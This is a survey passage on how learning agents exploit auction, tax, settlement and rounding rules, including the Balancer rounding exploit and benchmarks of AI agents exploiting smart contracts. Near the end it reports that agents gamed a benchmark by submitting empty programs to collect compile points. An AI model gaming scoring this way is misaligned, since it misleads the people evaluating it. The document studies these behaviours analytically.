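Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low bids in first-price auctions, then changed the learner. When they held the rate of random bidding constant, the agents kept returning to low bids. When they then changed only the starting entries, from 100 to 0, the agents reached equilibrium. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.25 also brought bids closer to equilibrium, even with optimistic starting entries.

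Bichler and colleagues suggest that high entries make low bids more stable. The update rule makes this plausible, because an agent that loses an auction still adds 0.99 times its highest entry to the calculation. An entry of 35 therefore drops by less than 0.02 after a loss, and a low bid can keep a high entry through hundreds of losses.

They also tried methods designed for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, including Exp3, which Cartea and colleagues also tested. Two Exp3 agents soon reached equilibrium. The original Q-learner also reached equilibrium when it played against an Exp3 agent, though more slowly. Most other pairings ended between 0.90 and 0.95. The main exception was UCB1, which gives a bonus to bids it has tried less often. Two UCB1 agents bid low, much like the original Q-learners.

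Fixed, identical values are also unusual, since an advertiser values some viewers more than others. Bichler and colleagues therefore ran auctions with three bidders whose values varied at random between 0 and 1. Equilibrium bidding would bring the seller 0.496 per first-price auction. Exp3 agents brought in 0.497, and the Q-learner that had bid low with fixed values brought in 0.506. The extra bidder may account for some of the change, but the low bids don't occur in every first-price auction.

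First-price revenue can also be low when nothing has gone wrong with learning. Firms that bid on behalf of advertisers often try to maximise return on investment, (v − p)/p, where v is the value and p the price. If an item is worth 1, halving the price from 0.50 to 0.25 raises the profit from 0.50 to 0.75 but triples the return from 1 to 3. A bidder that cares about returns is therefore willing to lose more auctions in order to pay less. With two such bidders, evenly spread values and a minimum price of 0.05, the equilibrium first-price bid is

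b = v / (1 − ln 0.05 + ln v)

For v = 1 this gives 0.25, whereas a bidder maximising profit would bid about 0.50. In a second-price auction, bidding the full value remains optimal. With three bidders, equilibrium revenue is 0.344 in the first-price auction and 0.502 in the second-price auction. A seller who saw only the bids could easily mistake the low first-price bids for collusion.

### A wider set of experiments

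Rawat (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions*, originally reported that first-price auctions brought in less revenue with every type of learner tested. The March 2026 version, retitled *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, reports six experiments whose results are more mixed.

One of them returns to Q-learners that all value the item at 1. Rawat varied ten factors at once, with two settings each, in 1,024 runs of 100,000 auctions. Bids go from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.10. Average revenue was about 0.82, and these were the effects of changing one factor, averaged over the settings of the others:

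| Change | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| Four bidders instead of two | +0.174 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0 | −0.091 |
| Agents correct one entry per auction instead of all | +0.073 |
| Minimum price of 0.50 instead of 0 | +0.050 |
| Agents see the previous winning bid | +0.036 |
| First-price instead of second-price | +0.006 |

The effect of the payment rule is too small to distinguish from zero. It varies with the other factors, and first-price auctions look worse when bidders are patient, as the earlier studies suggest. But Rawat's estimates imply that first-price revenue is only about 0.02 lower even with two patient bidders that correct one entry at a time, the combination closest to the original experiment, compared with the gap of 0.71 that Banchio and Skrzypacz found.

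Two design differences may explain much of this. Rawat's agents start by bidding entirely at random and explore for most of the run, which probably overwrites their starting entries. This would fit Rawat's finding that starting entries hardly matter. Rawat's grid also includes a bid of 1, equal to the item's value, which gives the second-price auction some equilibria that are very bad for the seller. If one agent bids 1 and the other bids 0, the winner pays nothing, and the loser can't gain by bidding more. Banchio and Skrzypacz ruled this out by stopping their grid at 0.95.

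Rawat's statistical model could also miss a large effect that depends on three or more factors together, because the model includes only single factors and pairs. It explains 42% of the variation in revenue and fails a test of whether it fits the data.

Banchio and Skrzypacz found that correcting every entry greatly raised first-price revenue, and Rawat's 2025 version found an effect in the same direction. The 2026 estimates instead imply that it lowers first-price revenue by about 0.035. Until someone explains this reversal, it weakens the case that better feedback to losers reliably helps the seller.

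In the other five experiments, values vary from auction to auction. LinUCB and Thompson sampling are learners that use the bidder's current information about its value. The last column gives the largest effect in each experiment, as a share of average revenue.

| Learner | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | Difference | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 0.819 | 0.813 | +1% | Four bidders instead of two: +21% |
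| Q-learning, varying values | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11% | Four bidders instead of two: +24% |
| LinUCB | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19% | Four bidders instead of two: +57% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.486 | 0.532 | −9% | Four bidders instead of two: +21% |
| Budget pacing, multiplicative | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9% | Loose budget instead of tight: +94% |
| Budget pacing, proportional-integral | 4,109 | 3,193 | +29% | Loose budget instead of tight: +72% |

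A first-price auction can bring in less revenue than a second-price auction even when its bids aren't too low. For Q-learners with varying values, Rawat's equilibrium formula gives an average revenue of about 0.44 under either payment rule. First-price revenue was close to that, at 0.432. Most of the revenue gap between the two auctions comes from second-price bidders paying more than they would in equilibrium.

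### Bidders with a budget

Advertising platforms commonly use pacing algorithms to spread an advertiser's budget over a period such as a day. The algorithm sets each bid by multiplying the advertiser's value for the viewer by a factor, which it lowers when spending is too fast and raises when spending is too slow. Rawat's multiplicative version adjusts the factor after each auction based on what the agent just paid, while the proportional-integral version adjusts it based on the total over- or underspend so far. Two or four advertisers compete in 100 periods of 1,000 auctions each, and the table's revenue figures are per period.

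First-price auctions are not at a disadvantage here, and they earn more with both versions. This is probably because a pacing agent bases its bid on its value and its spending, and never looks for the lowest bid that would still win. Nothing therefore brings a winning bid down to one increment above the rival's, and in a first-price auction the winner pays that bid in full.

The advantage also depends on bidders' budgets. In the proportional-integral experiment, Rawat's estimates imply that first-price auctions earned about 1,700 more per period when budgets were loose but only about 130 more when they were tight. A tight budget limits what the seller can earn under either rule.

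Bichler and colleagues' bidders, who maximise return on investment, also represent advertising software, yet they make first-price auctions less profitable for the seller. The two results are compatible because one kind of software chooses each bid to get the best return, while the other scales its bids to use up a budget. A platform would need to know which kind its customers use before it could predict the effect of changing the payment rule. Data from real exchanges haven't settled the matter. Bichler and colleagues note that some exchanges reported large losses after moving to first-price auctions, but that they switched at different times and advertising demand was also changing.

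### Language models as bidders

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, whose design for pricing agents Garra reused, also had language models bid in first-price auctions. They report that their main findings on pricing extend to auctions. Without being told to collude, the models reach outcomes that favour themselves over the other side of the market, which in an auction means low bids. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions affect how strongly the outcomes favour the models.

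The outcome resembles Banchio and Skrzypacz's, but the cause can't be quite the same, because a language model has no table of estimates and so no outdated entry drawing it back to 0.30. In the pricing experiments, Fish and colleagues trace part of the effect to the models' concern about starting a price war. A bidder with the same concern might decline to outbid its rival by one increment even when it knows that would be profitable in the current auction. Better information about the winning bid would then raise bids less than it did for the Q-learners, and might even make a bidding war easier to anticipate.

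### Increment, payment rule or learner?

On Banchio and Skrzypacz's grid, the increment can lower the equilibrium price in a first-price auction from 0.95 to 0.90. The rest of the drop, from 0.90 to 0.24, comes from how the agents learn. The increment still matters in that part of the drop, because it determines how far above its rival's bid a winning agent's bid ends up.

A finer increment might not help the seller, though. With steps of 0.01, the best reply to 0.20 would be 0.21, so the agents would stay even closer to their old bids. In Cartea and colleagues' market, by contrast, finer ticks brought the equilibria closer together and lowered most learners' excess profits. Nobody has properly tested whether finer increments help the seller in auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz used only steps of 0.05, as did Bichler and colleagues when they repeated the experiment. Rawat compared steps of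 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 and found that the same factors mattered most, but we can't tell from this whether bids went up or down.

The effect of the payment rule depends on the learner. Switching from second-price to first-price lowers the seller's revenue by 0.71 with the original Q-learners and by at most about 0.05 with Exp3, but raises it with pacing software. The learner also matters when the payment rule stays the same, since changing only the starting entries moved first-price bids from low values to equilibrium.

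The agents come close to boundary exploitation only when they choose to bid one increment above a rival. Their bids stay low because they fail to keep outbidding each other, and a newcomer that knew those bids could win every auction by bidding 0.05 more.

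## Thresholds and rounding: when splitting or shifting an amount pays

To profit from a bid increment, a bidder has to choose the right bid. With a tax or a fee, people can often also profit by dividing the same total differently. For example, a business can send an invoice in December or in January, and a trader can place one large order or many small ones.

How an amount is divided between periods or transactions affects the total charge if the rule applies to each one separately and isn't linear. A linear rule charges the same percentage of every amount. Rules with brackets, thresholds, minimum fees or rounding aren't linear.

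### The same total, divided differently

Suppose a tax takes 40% of the first 100 coins earned in a period and 10% of anything above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 40 each time, or 80 in all. Someone who earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other pays 40 on the first 100 and 10 on the rest, or 50 in all. The table compares these two people under this tax and two others.

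| Tax | Earns 100 and 100 | Earns 200 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on the first 100, 10% above | 80 | 50 |
| 10% on the first 100, 40% above | 20 | 50 |
| 25% on everything | 50 | 50 |

Moving a coin of income from one period to another saves tax if the marginal rate, the rate on the next coin earned, is lower in the period it moves to. Concentrating income in one period therefore saves tax when marginal rates fall as income rises, and spreading it evenly saves tax when they rise.

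Shifting income between periods sometimes saves nothing until enough has moved. Under the first tax, someone who earns 150 in each period pays 90 in total, and still pays 90 after shifting to 200 and 100, because each coin moved is taxed at 10% in either period. The total starts to fall only when one period's income drops below 100, and it reaches 60 at a split of 300 and 0. A learner that tried only small changes from 150 and 150 would see no reason to go on. Starting from 100 and 100, however, each coin moved saves 0.30 straight away.

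Rounding usually rewards splitting instead. Suppose an exchange charges a fee of 0.3% and rounds it down to whole cents. The fee on a single $1,000 trade is $3. The fee on a $3.32 trade is 0.996 cents, which rounds down to zero, so a trader who splits the $1,000 into 302 trades of at most $3.32 pays no fee. If the exchange rounded up, the trader would pay a cent on each of those 302 trades, or $3.02 in total, slightly more than the fee on a single trade. If it rounded to the nearest cent, splitting could still avoid the fee, but each trade could be at most about $1.66.

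Splitting this way saves just under a cent per trade, so it pays only if placing an extra trade costs less than that.

A program that learns by trial and error could easily miss this saving. Ten trades of $100 save nothing, because each owes exactly 30 cents, and splitting into n trades always saves less than n cents. The program would have to make hundreds of tiny trades to save much, and ordinary price movements could hide a gain of a few cents.

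### Simulated taxpayers with uneven incomes

The most direct evidence that learning agents shift amounts between periods comes from Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020). *The AI Economist* simulates a small economy in which four agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and earns its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each run has ten tax periods of 100 steps. At the end of each period, the simulator taxes what each agent earned in that period and shares the revenue equally among all four.

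The agents are neural networks trained with PPO, one of the methods from the pricing experiments. Their reward rises with the coins they have accumulated and falls with the work they have done. They can see the current tax rates.

Zheng and colleagues compared four tax systems with the same seven income brackets, taken from the US federal income tax and scaled so that $1,000 became one coin. The first had no tax, and the second used the federal rates, which rise from 10% to 37%. The third used a formula by the economist Saez that sets rates based on the distribution of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to taxes. In the fourth, another neural network, the "AI Economist" of the paper's title, learned to set the rates with the aim of maximising equality multiplied by total output.

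Under both the Saez formula and the learned rates, the agents alternated between high-income and low-income periods and so paid less tax than if they had earned their average income every period. Both systems have marginal rates that fall over part of the income range. In the follow-up, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), the learned rates were highest on income between about 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side, up to about 510. In a period with several hundred coins, much of the income is therefore taxed at a low rate. Both papers chart the saving but don't state its size in the text.

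The follow-up found no such tax saving under the federal rates. Those rates rise with income, so alternating between high and low earnings would have increased an agent's tax. Under the published brackets, an agent that earns 200 coins in each of two periods pays about 91 coins in total, while one that earns 400 and then nothing pays about 115.

This comparison is weaker evidence of learning than it appears. If marginal rates fall with income, an uneven income is taxed less than a steady one with the same total, whatever caused the unevenness. For example, an agent might spend one period buying materials and the next building houses, for reasons unrelated to tax. If rates rise with income, the same unevenness increases the bill. Agents that ignored taxes could therefore show a saving under one system and none under the other. Comparing how much incomes vary under each system would be better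 evidence.

Another test would be to move the cut-off at 160 coins and see whether the agents' high-income periods moved with it, but Zheng and colleagues kept the cut-offs fixed in the experiments with AI agents. The rates could also change between periods, so some of the variation in income may come from agents working harder when rates were low. Still, the agents could see the rates and trained for hundreds of millions of steps with the tax built into their reward, so they plausibly learned to shift income on purpose.

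Shifting income between periods is also easier in the simulation than it is for most people. The reward depends on total coins, and an agent has no rent to pay when it earns little. Work lowers the reward by the same amount whenever the agent does it, and the agent can store wood and stone until it wants to build.

The other agents pay for part of the saving. If one agent cuts its tax by 30 coins by shifting its income, each of the four agents receives 7.5 coins less revenue. That leaves the agent 22.5 coins better off and each of the others 7.5 coins worse off.

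Despite this shifting, the learned tax rates scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality multiplied by output in the 2020 paper, and over 12% higher in the four-agent economy of the 2021 paper. The network that set the rates had trained alongside the agents, so its rates already accounted for their shifting. These results don't show that the network would work well against taxpayers who use a tactic that was absent from its training.

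### Bunching below a threshold

Human taxpayers respond to thresholds too, often by staying just below them. Economists call the resulting cluster of incomes or turnovers near a threshold "bunching".

The British VAT threshold of £90,000 gives businesses a strong reason to bunch just below it. A registered business usually has to charge VAT at 20%. If it can't raise its prices, a sixth of what its customers pay goes to the government. On an annual turnover of £90,000, that is £15,000, before subtracting any VAT the business can reclaim on its purchases. It would need a turnover of £108,000 to have £90,000 left. We should therefore expect many businesses just below the threshold and few just above it.

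A bend in the tax schedule gives people a weaker reason to stop at the threshold. If the marginal rate rises from 10% to 40% at 100 coins, the next coin earned is worth 0.6 coins after tax instead of 0.9. Some people will stop at 100, and others will keep earning.

The simulated taxpayers may have done something similar. The learned tax has a low-rate bracket that ends at about 510 coins, where the rate rises again. In the 2021 paper, Zheng and colleagues found at least 64% more incomes between 204 and 510 coins than under the other systems, and 92% fewer above 510. This fits bunching, but the bracket is so wide that the counts don't show whether incomes clustered just below 510. Agents that alternated their incomes to use the low rate would also have had incomes in this bracket.

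Bunching in human tax data is also harder to interpret because a tax return shows only what someone reported. It could mean that people worked less, delayed invoices or left out cash sales. The simulator counts the simulated agents' coins, so they can't misreport and can only change how much they work and when.

Alternating incomes over several years also takes more control than stopping below a cut-off. An employee's salary arrives every month regardless of the tax brackets. Self-employed people and companies are closer to the simulated agents because they can often choose when to finish a job or send a bill.

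More recent tax simulations use language models. *LLM Economist* (2025) gives its simulated workers varied personas and has a language model search for good marginal tax rates. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a tax system designed by a language model produced better social outcomes than three alternatives, including the Saez formula. These results are about choosing tax rates, so they don't show whether taxpayers advised by a language model would shift income between years, although the calculation in the first table would be easy for a current model.

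### One price for six intervals

In Australia's national electricity market, the length of the payment period affected how companies behaved. The operator decides every five minutes which generators should run and sets a price for those five minutes. Until 2021, it paid generators by the half hour, at the average of the six five-minute prices. The Australian Energy Market Commission's decision, *National Electricity Amendment (Five Minute Settlement) Rule 2017* (2017), explains that the metering and data processing of the 1990s couldn't handle five-minute payments.

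If p₁ to p₆ are the prices and q₁ to q₆ are a generator's output in the six intervals, the two methods pay:

half-hour settlement = (p₁ + … + p₆)/6 × (q₁ + … + q₆)

five-minute settlement = p₁q₁ + … + p₆q₆

Half-hour settlement pays a generator the correct amount if its output is steady. It overpays a generator that produces mostly in the cheap intervals and underpays one that produces mostly in the expensive ones.

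Suppose a sudden shortage raises the price to $12,000 per megawatt-hour in the first of six intervals, and the price is $60 in the other five. The average is $2,050. The table shows what two generators would earn.

| Output | Half-hour settlement | Five-minute settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MWh during the shortage, then nothing | $20,500 | $120,000 |
| Nothing during the shortage, then 10 MWh in each later interval | $102,500 | $3,000 |

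The generator that produced power during the shortage earns much less than the one that started after it ended. AEMC found that responses could come up to 25 minutes after the system needed them. According to the Australian Energy Council (2021), an industry body, companies kept raising output or cutting consumption after the cause of a price spike had passed, because the half-hour average price was still high.

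A generator could also profit from the average by causing a price spike. Sun Metals, a zinc producer that asked for the rule change in 2015, complained that half-hour settlement encouraged "strategic late rebidding", in which generators withdrew capacity to influence the price.

This could be profitable for a large generator that normally produces 50 MWh in every five-minute interval at $60 per MWh, earning $18,000 per half hour. If it withdraws half its output in the last interval and the price jumps to $12,000, half-hour settlement pays it the average price of $2,050 for all 275 MWh, or about $564,000. With five-minute settlement it would earn $315,000, because the high price would apply only to the last 25 MWh.

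Shorter settlement periods reduce the reward for withdrawing capacity but don't remove it. A company large enough to move the price can still gain by withdrawing capacity within a five-minute period. Half-hour averaging adds to the gain by applying the price spike to electricity the company has already sold.

As a buyer, Sun Metals had to cut consumption for the whole half hour to avoid a high price that might last five minutes. These cuts disrupted its zinc production.

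AEMC approved five-minute settlement in November 2017 and planned to start it in July 2021. AEMO, the market operator, later asked for a delay, which AEMC's *Five minute and global settlement delay* (2020) considered. AEMO's *Five Minute Settlements* gives the starting date as 1 October 2021. AEMC didn't commission a detailed model of the benefits. It argued that small improvements would cover the cost in such a large market, since a cut of 50 cents per megawatt-hour in the average wholesale price would save nearly $100 million a year.

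Companies made these decisions, and learning agents may or may not find the same opportunities. *Effect of market design on strategic bidding behavior* (Poplavskaya, Lago and de Vries, 2020) studied learning agents in the related setting of European balancing markets, where grid operators buy last-minute changes in supply. Some simulated sellers bid their true costs, while others followed a fixed strategy or used a form of reinforcement learning. When a few strategic sellers dominated the market, prices could reach four to five times the competitive level. Average prices were lower when every successful seller received the price of the most expensive accepted bid than when each received the price it had bid.

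That result is about market power and payment rules. European companies submit their schedules in steps, usually of 15 minutes, while demand changes continuously, which causes small imbalances. Poplavskaya and colleagues deliberately left these out, so their experiment can't show whether agents learn to use the edges of an interval.

### Moving an average to gain elsewhere

The late withdrawal worked because one interval's price affected the payment for the other five. Financial benchmarks create a similar opportunity on a larger scale. A benchmark is a published figure, such as an average of recent trading prices, that determines who pays whom under other contracts. Someone who holds such a contract may be willing to lose money on trades that move the benchmark.

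Suppose a benchmark is the average price of 100 trades of one share each. The going price is $50, but a trader buys ten of the shares at $51 each. It overpays by $10 in total and raises the benchmark by 10 cents. If it also holds a contract that pays $1,000 for every dollar the benchmark rises, it receives $100 and is $90 ahead. The sellers of the ten shares gain $10, and the other party to the contract loses $100.

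Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market with one such manipulator and many ordinary traders who had no stake in the benchmark. The ordinary traders used simple, non-learning strategies that economists call zero-intelligence. The manipulator used either a zero-intelligence strategy or one learned through deep reinforcement learning.

The manipulator did worse in the market but gained much more from its outside holdings. The market's participants as a group gained less from trading, but their total gain rose when the manipulator's gain from the benchmark was included. A regulator that looked only at this total could conclude that manipulation had helped. People outside the market who held the opposite position lost money, as in the example.

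This shows that an agent can learn to accept losses in one place for a larger gain in another, provided its reward includes both. Moving an average can be profitable even with no threshold nearby, so this behavior isn't necessarily boundary exploitation. If the benchmark counted only trades from a short window and the agent concentrated its trades there, part of the gain would depend on a boundary.

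### A rounding error worth over $100 million

A trader who avoids a 0.3% fee on a $1,000 trade saves at most $3. Rounding can do far more damage when a program uses the rounded number to set a price, because the error then affects every trade at that price.

Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, suffered a loss of this kind on 3 November 2025. It runs on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold funds and carry out trades automatically. People trade against shared pools of currencies at prices set by a formula. According to the news site AMBCrypto, Balancer confirmed in a preliminary report two days later that a rounding error in one family of pools had made the theft possible.

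The program converted amounts between different scales before and after its calculations. *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026), by the security firm BlockSec, traces the loss to inconsistent rounding in these conversions, which distorted the price of the token representing a share in the pool. *Tiny Bug, Huge Loss* (Underhill, 2025) says the attackers drained funds through many tiny gains.

Estimates of the losses differ. Trail of Bits, another security firm, worked with Balancer after the attack. Its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the losses at more than $100 million across nine blockchain networks. AMBCrypto reports $128 million across seven. BlockSec estimates over $125 million, including losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code, with about $45 million reportedly recovered.

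Programmers of such systems already had a rule of thumb, which was to round in the system's favour. In the fee example, that means rounding up. Trail of Bits concludes that this rule is no longer enough to catch unusual cases. A program may round several times before it reaches a price, and a rounding choice that looks safe at one step can help an attacker at a later one.

These accounts describe an attack by people and don't credit an AI agent with finding the flaw. But the case shows how much money can depend on a rounding rule, and that such a flaw can remain in a system holding hundreds of millions of dollars.

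### Can AI agents find arithmetic flaws?

Smart contracts are a good place to look for an answer because agents can be tested on them without risking anyone's money. Researchers can copy the state of a blockchain from just before a real attack, run an agent on the copy and measure how much the agent would have taken.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested language-model agents on 120 known flaws from security-audit contests. They tested 26 combinations of model, settings and surrounding software, the best of which found 47.5% of the flaws. All 26 missed a flaw that depended on whether a multiplication should round up or down. Three of the other hardest tasks had average detection rates of 4%, and the paper lists subtle rounding errors among the reasons tasks were hard.

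The agents were better at spotting cruder arithmetic flaws. Peng and colleagues also collected 22 real attacks that took place after every model they tested had been released. Nearly all the agents spotted six of the underlying flaws, including an unchecked overflow, where a multiplication produces a number too large for the program to store. An agent can recognize this kind of flaw from a familiar pattern in the code, but to spot a rounding flaw it has to work out who benefits from each rounding and whether anyone can repeat the operation cheaply.

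Spotting a flaw was also much easier than profiting from it. Five agents each had six hours and no hints for each of the 22 attacks, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. Two of the paper's three authors have ties to BlockSec, which sells security audits and so has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that agents can't replace human auditors. Models have improved a good deal since these tests in early March 2026.

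Three months later, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 541 past attacks and reported different results. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, correctly identified 37.5% of the flaws it had to find by itself. In a separate test of 200 cases, it recovered an average of 43.7% of the original attackers' profit, with each case capped at 100%. This profit totaled $57.4 million on copies of the blockchains, at a cost of $2.39 per case.

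Only part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' zero is progress. Huang and colleagues told the agents what type of flaw to exploit and which function contained it. Many of the attacks were also old enough for the models to have read about them in training, which seems to help more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score was 36.3% on older attacks and 20.9% on attacks that happened after the models' training data ended, while its exploitation score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%.

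About 32% of the 541 attacks relied on what Huang and colleagues call accounting errors. GPT-5.5 probably exploited some errors of this kind, because if the 200 exploitation cases had a similar mix, it would have needed to average about 64% on the other cases to reach its score without them. But the category includes overflows and wrong fee formulas as well as rounding, and the benchmark doesn't score rounding separately.

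The scoring may also miss cases where an agent understood a flaw but mislabeled it. An agent gets credit for detection only if it names both the right function and the right type of flaw, and the most common mistake was labeling an accounting error as price manipulation. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, BlockSec describes the Balancer loss as price manipulation made possible by lost precision.

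There is therefore little evidence that AI agents find rounding flaws. In the clearest individual test, every agent missed the flaw. Later results are too broad to show whether newer models would find it, but they show that agents can profit from many known flaws once someone tells them where to look.

Agents also found a much simpler step in the benchmark's scoring. In an early version, any attack program that compiled earned 0.3 points, even if it took no money, so agents submitted empty programs to collect the points. Huang and colleagues removed the bonus, and an agent now has to make a profit to score.

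## Deadlines and batch timing

Under half-hour settlement, Australian generators could profit by choosing when within the half hour to produce. Traders facing a deadline have a similar choice. They can act while others still have time to respond, or wait until it is too late for them to.

### Why a late bid can pay

eBay auctions have a hard close, meaning that they end at a fixed time. Amazon, which also ran auctions around 2000, used a soft close. If a bid arrived in the last ten minutes, the auction continued until ten minutes had passed without another.

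Both sites bid automatically for their users. A bidder enters a secret maximum, and the site raises the bid only as far as needed to keep that bidder ahead. The winner pays one increment more than the second-highest maximum. This looks like a second-price auction, in which Ana could do no better than bid her true value. eBay advised people to enter their maximum early and let the software bid for them.

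On eBay, unlike in a sealed-bid auction, bidders can react to each other's bids. *The Timing of Bids in Internet Auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2002) describes a bidder who would pay up to $100 for an antique coin. The only rival would pay up to $110 but starts low and bids higher only when outbid.

Suppose the rival's maximum so far is $20 and the increment is $1. If the first bidder enters $100 with a day to go, the rival keeps raising their maximum and wins the coin for $101. By waiting until the last second to enter $100, the first bidder wins it for $21 and is $79 better off. A soft close would give the rival another ten minutes to respond, and the first bidder would lose the $79 gain.

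Waiting is risky because a last-second bid may not arrive in time. Of 73 late bidders whom Ockenfels and Roth surveyed, 86% had started at least one bid that missed the close. If nine in ten late bids arrive, waiting is worth about $71 on average in this example, which is much better than losing the coin. A late bidder on Amazon would run the same risk for no gain.

Late bidding, or sniping, can also be profitable when nobody bids incrementally. *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2006) proves this for two bidders who value an item equally. Suppose both value it at $100, the minimum bid is $1, and a last-second bid arrives with probability 0.9. If both bid early, the price goes to $100 and neither gains anything. If both wait, each has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance of being the only one whose bid arrives and winning the item for $1. Each bidder's expected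 gain is then $8.91, and the seller's average revenue falls from $100 to about $81.

A bidder could break this arrangement by bidding $100 early. That bid would be certain to arrive and would win for $1 whenever the other bidder's late bid got lost, an expected gain of $9.90. To prevent this, each bidder's strategy is to answer an early bid with an early bid of $100, which leaves both with no profit. The arrangement therefore depends on a threat of punishment, as Calvano and colleagues' definition of collusion requires. The arrangement fails under a soft close because a late bid that arrives reopens the bidding. Ockenfels and Roth prove that nobody bids at the last moment in the soft-close version of this example, though they warn that other assumptions could give other results.

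Experts have another reason to wait. Suppose a dealer can tell that a coin is genuine, and a collector can't but would pay more for a genuine one. If the dealer bids early, the collector can infer that the coin is genuine and outbid the dealer.

### Evidence from eBay and Amazon

Ockenfels and Roth compared 480 auctions of computers and antiques, half on eBay and half on Amazon, that ended between October 1999 and January 2000. For Amazon, they timed each bid relative to when the auction would have ended without it.

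| Auctions whose last bid came in the | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| last 10 minutes | 55% | 11% |
| last 5 minutes | 50% | 3% |
| last minute | 37% | 0.4% |
| last 10 seconds | 12% | 0% |

More experienced bidders bid later on eBay but seem to have bid earlier on Amazon, although the Amazon result is statistically weaker. If people bid late only because they procrastinate, experience shouldn't have opposite effects on the two sites.

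The sites differed in other ways, such as the number of bidders they attracted. But Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth found the same pattern in a laboratory experiment where only the closing rule differed.

The evidence on motives favours the explanation that people bid late in response to rivals who bid incrementally. In 308 eBay auctions from October 2000, 38% of bidders bid more than once, and they tended to be less experienced than those who bid once. In the laboratory, late bidding was more common when last-second bids always arrived than when they could fail. If late bidding were collusive, it should have been less common when every bid arrived, because the collusion then yields nothing. The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the first sample, 59% of eBay's antiques auctions had a last bid in the final five minutes, compared with 40% of its computer auctions, but in the later sample the two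 categories did not differ significantly.

Bidders soon began using software to bid late for them. Services such as esnipe.com placed bids seconds before the close, and most of these services were for eBay rather than Amazon. When esnipe's owner sold the service in a ten-day auction on eBay, the first bid came on the tenth day, and the price rose by more than $10,000 in the last minute. These programs didn't learn anything, because users set the bid times.

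### Agents that discover late bidding

*Internet Auctions with Artificial Adaptive Agents* (Duffy and Ünver, 2007) tested whether software could find this tactic without human examples to copy, using a form of the digital evolution described earlier. Each auction has eight periods, and a strategy specifies when to bid a third, two thirds or all of the item's value. A strategy can switch between two such plans depending on whether rivals bid late in the previous auction. Each bid in the last period has a 90% chance of arriving.

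The program starts with 30 random strategies and repeatedly matches them against each other in runs of 20 auctions. It keeps the six that earn the most, builds 24 new ones by combining parts of successful strategies, and makes a few random changes. It repeats this for 4,000 generations. The table shows the share of bidders that ended up bidding in the last period, averaged over 20 simulations.

| Bidders | Hard close | Soft close |
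|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 9% |
| 3 | 32% | 4% |
| 4 | 7% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

These agents could choose when to bid, and they learned to use that choice. With two bidders and a hard close, an agent using the most common type of strategy bid late as long as its rival did. If the rival bid early, the agent bid early in the next auction. It returned to bidding late after an auction in which the rival had bid early again. This resembles the threat in Ockenfels and Roth's equilibrium, except that the punishment comes one auction later.

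Late bidding almost disappeared when agents met for only one auction at a time, so that they had no later auction in which to punish anyone. It also depended on bidders having similar values. In the main simulations, all values were within 0.05% of the average. When the gap between the highest and lowest possible values was as large as the average, only about 2% of bidders bid late. Collusive sniping therefore seems to require a few similar bidders who meet repeatedly.

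Sniping against incremental bidders is less fragile. Duffy and Ünver replaced one bidder with a fixed program that raised its bid only when it was losing. In a hard-close auction against this program, a single adaptive agent bid late nearly 85% of the time, even though no bids got lost and the agent adapted after every auction.

### Do language models discover it or remember it?

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares the bidding of five language models with that of people in a range of auctions. The September 2026 version also tests closing rules with one of the models, GPT-4o. Three copies of it bid against each other for an item over ten periods, described to them as days. Each copy has its own value for the item, drawn at random between $0 and $99, and can raise its maximum bid or hold in each period. In the last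 period all three decide at once, so none of them can respond to the others' final bids.

Shah and colleagues ran 30 auctions with a hard close and 30 with a soft close, in which a late change of leader added another period. They recorded when the eventual winner last raised its maximum. Under the hard close, the winner did so in the last scheduled period in 19 auctions (63%). Under the soft close, it did so in the last scheduled period in two auctions (7%) and in an extra period in one more. The median time of the winner's last raise was the last period under the hard close and between the fifth and sixth under the soft close.

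The closing rule clearly affected the timing, but the measure doesn't distinguish waiting from bidding incrementally. A winner would count as a late bidder whether it raised its maximum a little every day or stayed out until the final day.

It's also unclear whether waiting was profitable. As Shah and colleagues describe the simulation, no bids get lost, so bidders can't gain from the collusive arrangement. Each bidder knows its own value, so there is no expertise to hide. The main remaining reason to wait is that rivals may bid incrementally, so whether a late bid gained anything would depend on whether the other copies of GPT-4o did that.

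GPT-4o could choose when to bid, but its timing may have come from its training text rather than from reasoning about the auction. That text very probably included advice about sniping on eBay, and the instructions told bidders under both rules that they were in an eBay auction. Since both groups were told this, the eBay name alone can't explain why they behaved differently. But people have written a good deal about how soft closes discourage sniping, so the difference could come from the training text too.

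In sealed-bid second-price auctions, people who don't bid their true value usually bid too high, whereas GPT-4o usually bid too low. This difference is only weak evidence that the model isn't recalling sniping from its training data, because there is plenty of published advice and software for sniping but few guides to overbidding.

A better test of whether an agent understands why sniping works would be to change its rivals. Waiting helps against scripted rivals that raise their bids little by little, but gains nothing against rivals that enter their full value on the first day and never change it. Once it has seen how its rivals behave, an agent that understands sniping should wait more often against the first group, whereas one that follows a habit would wait equally often against both.

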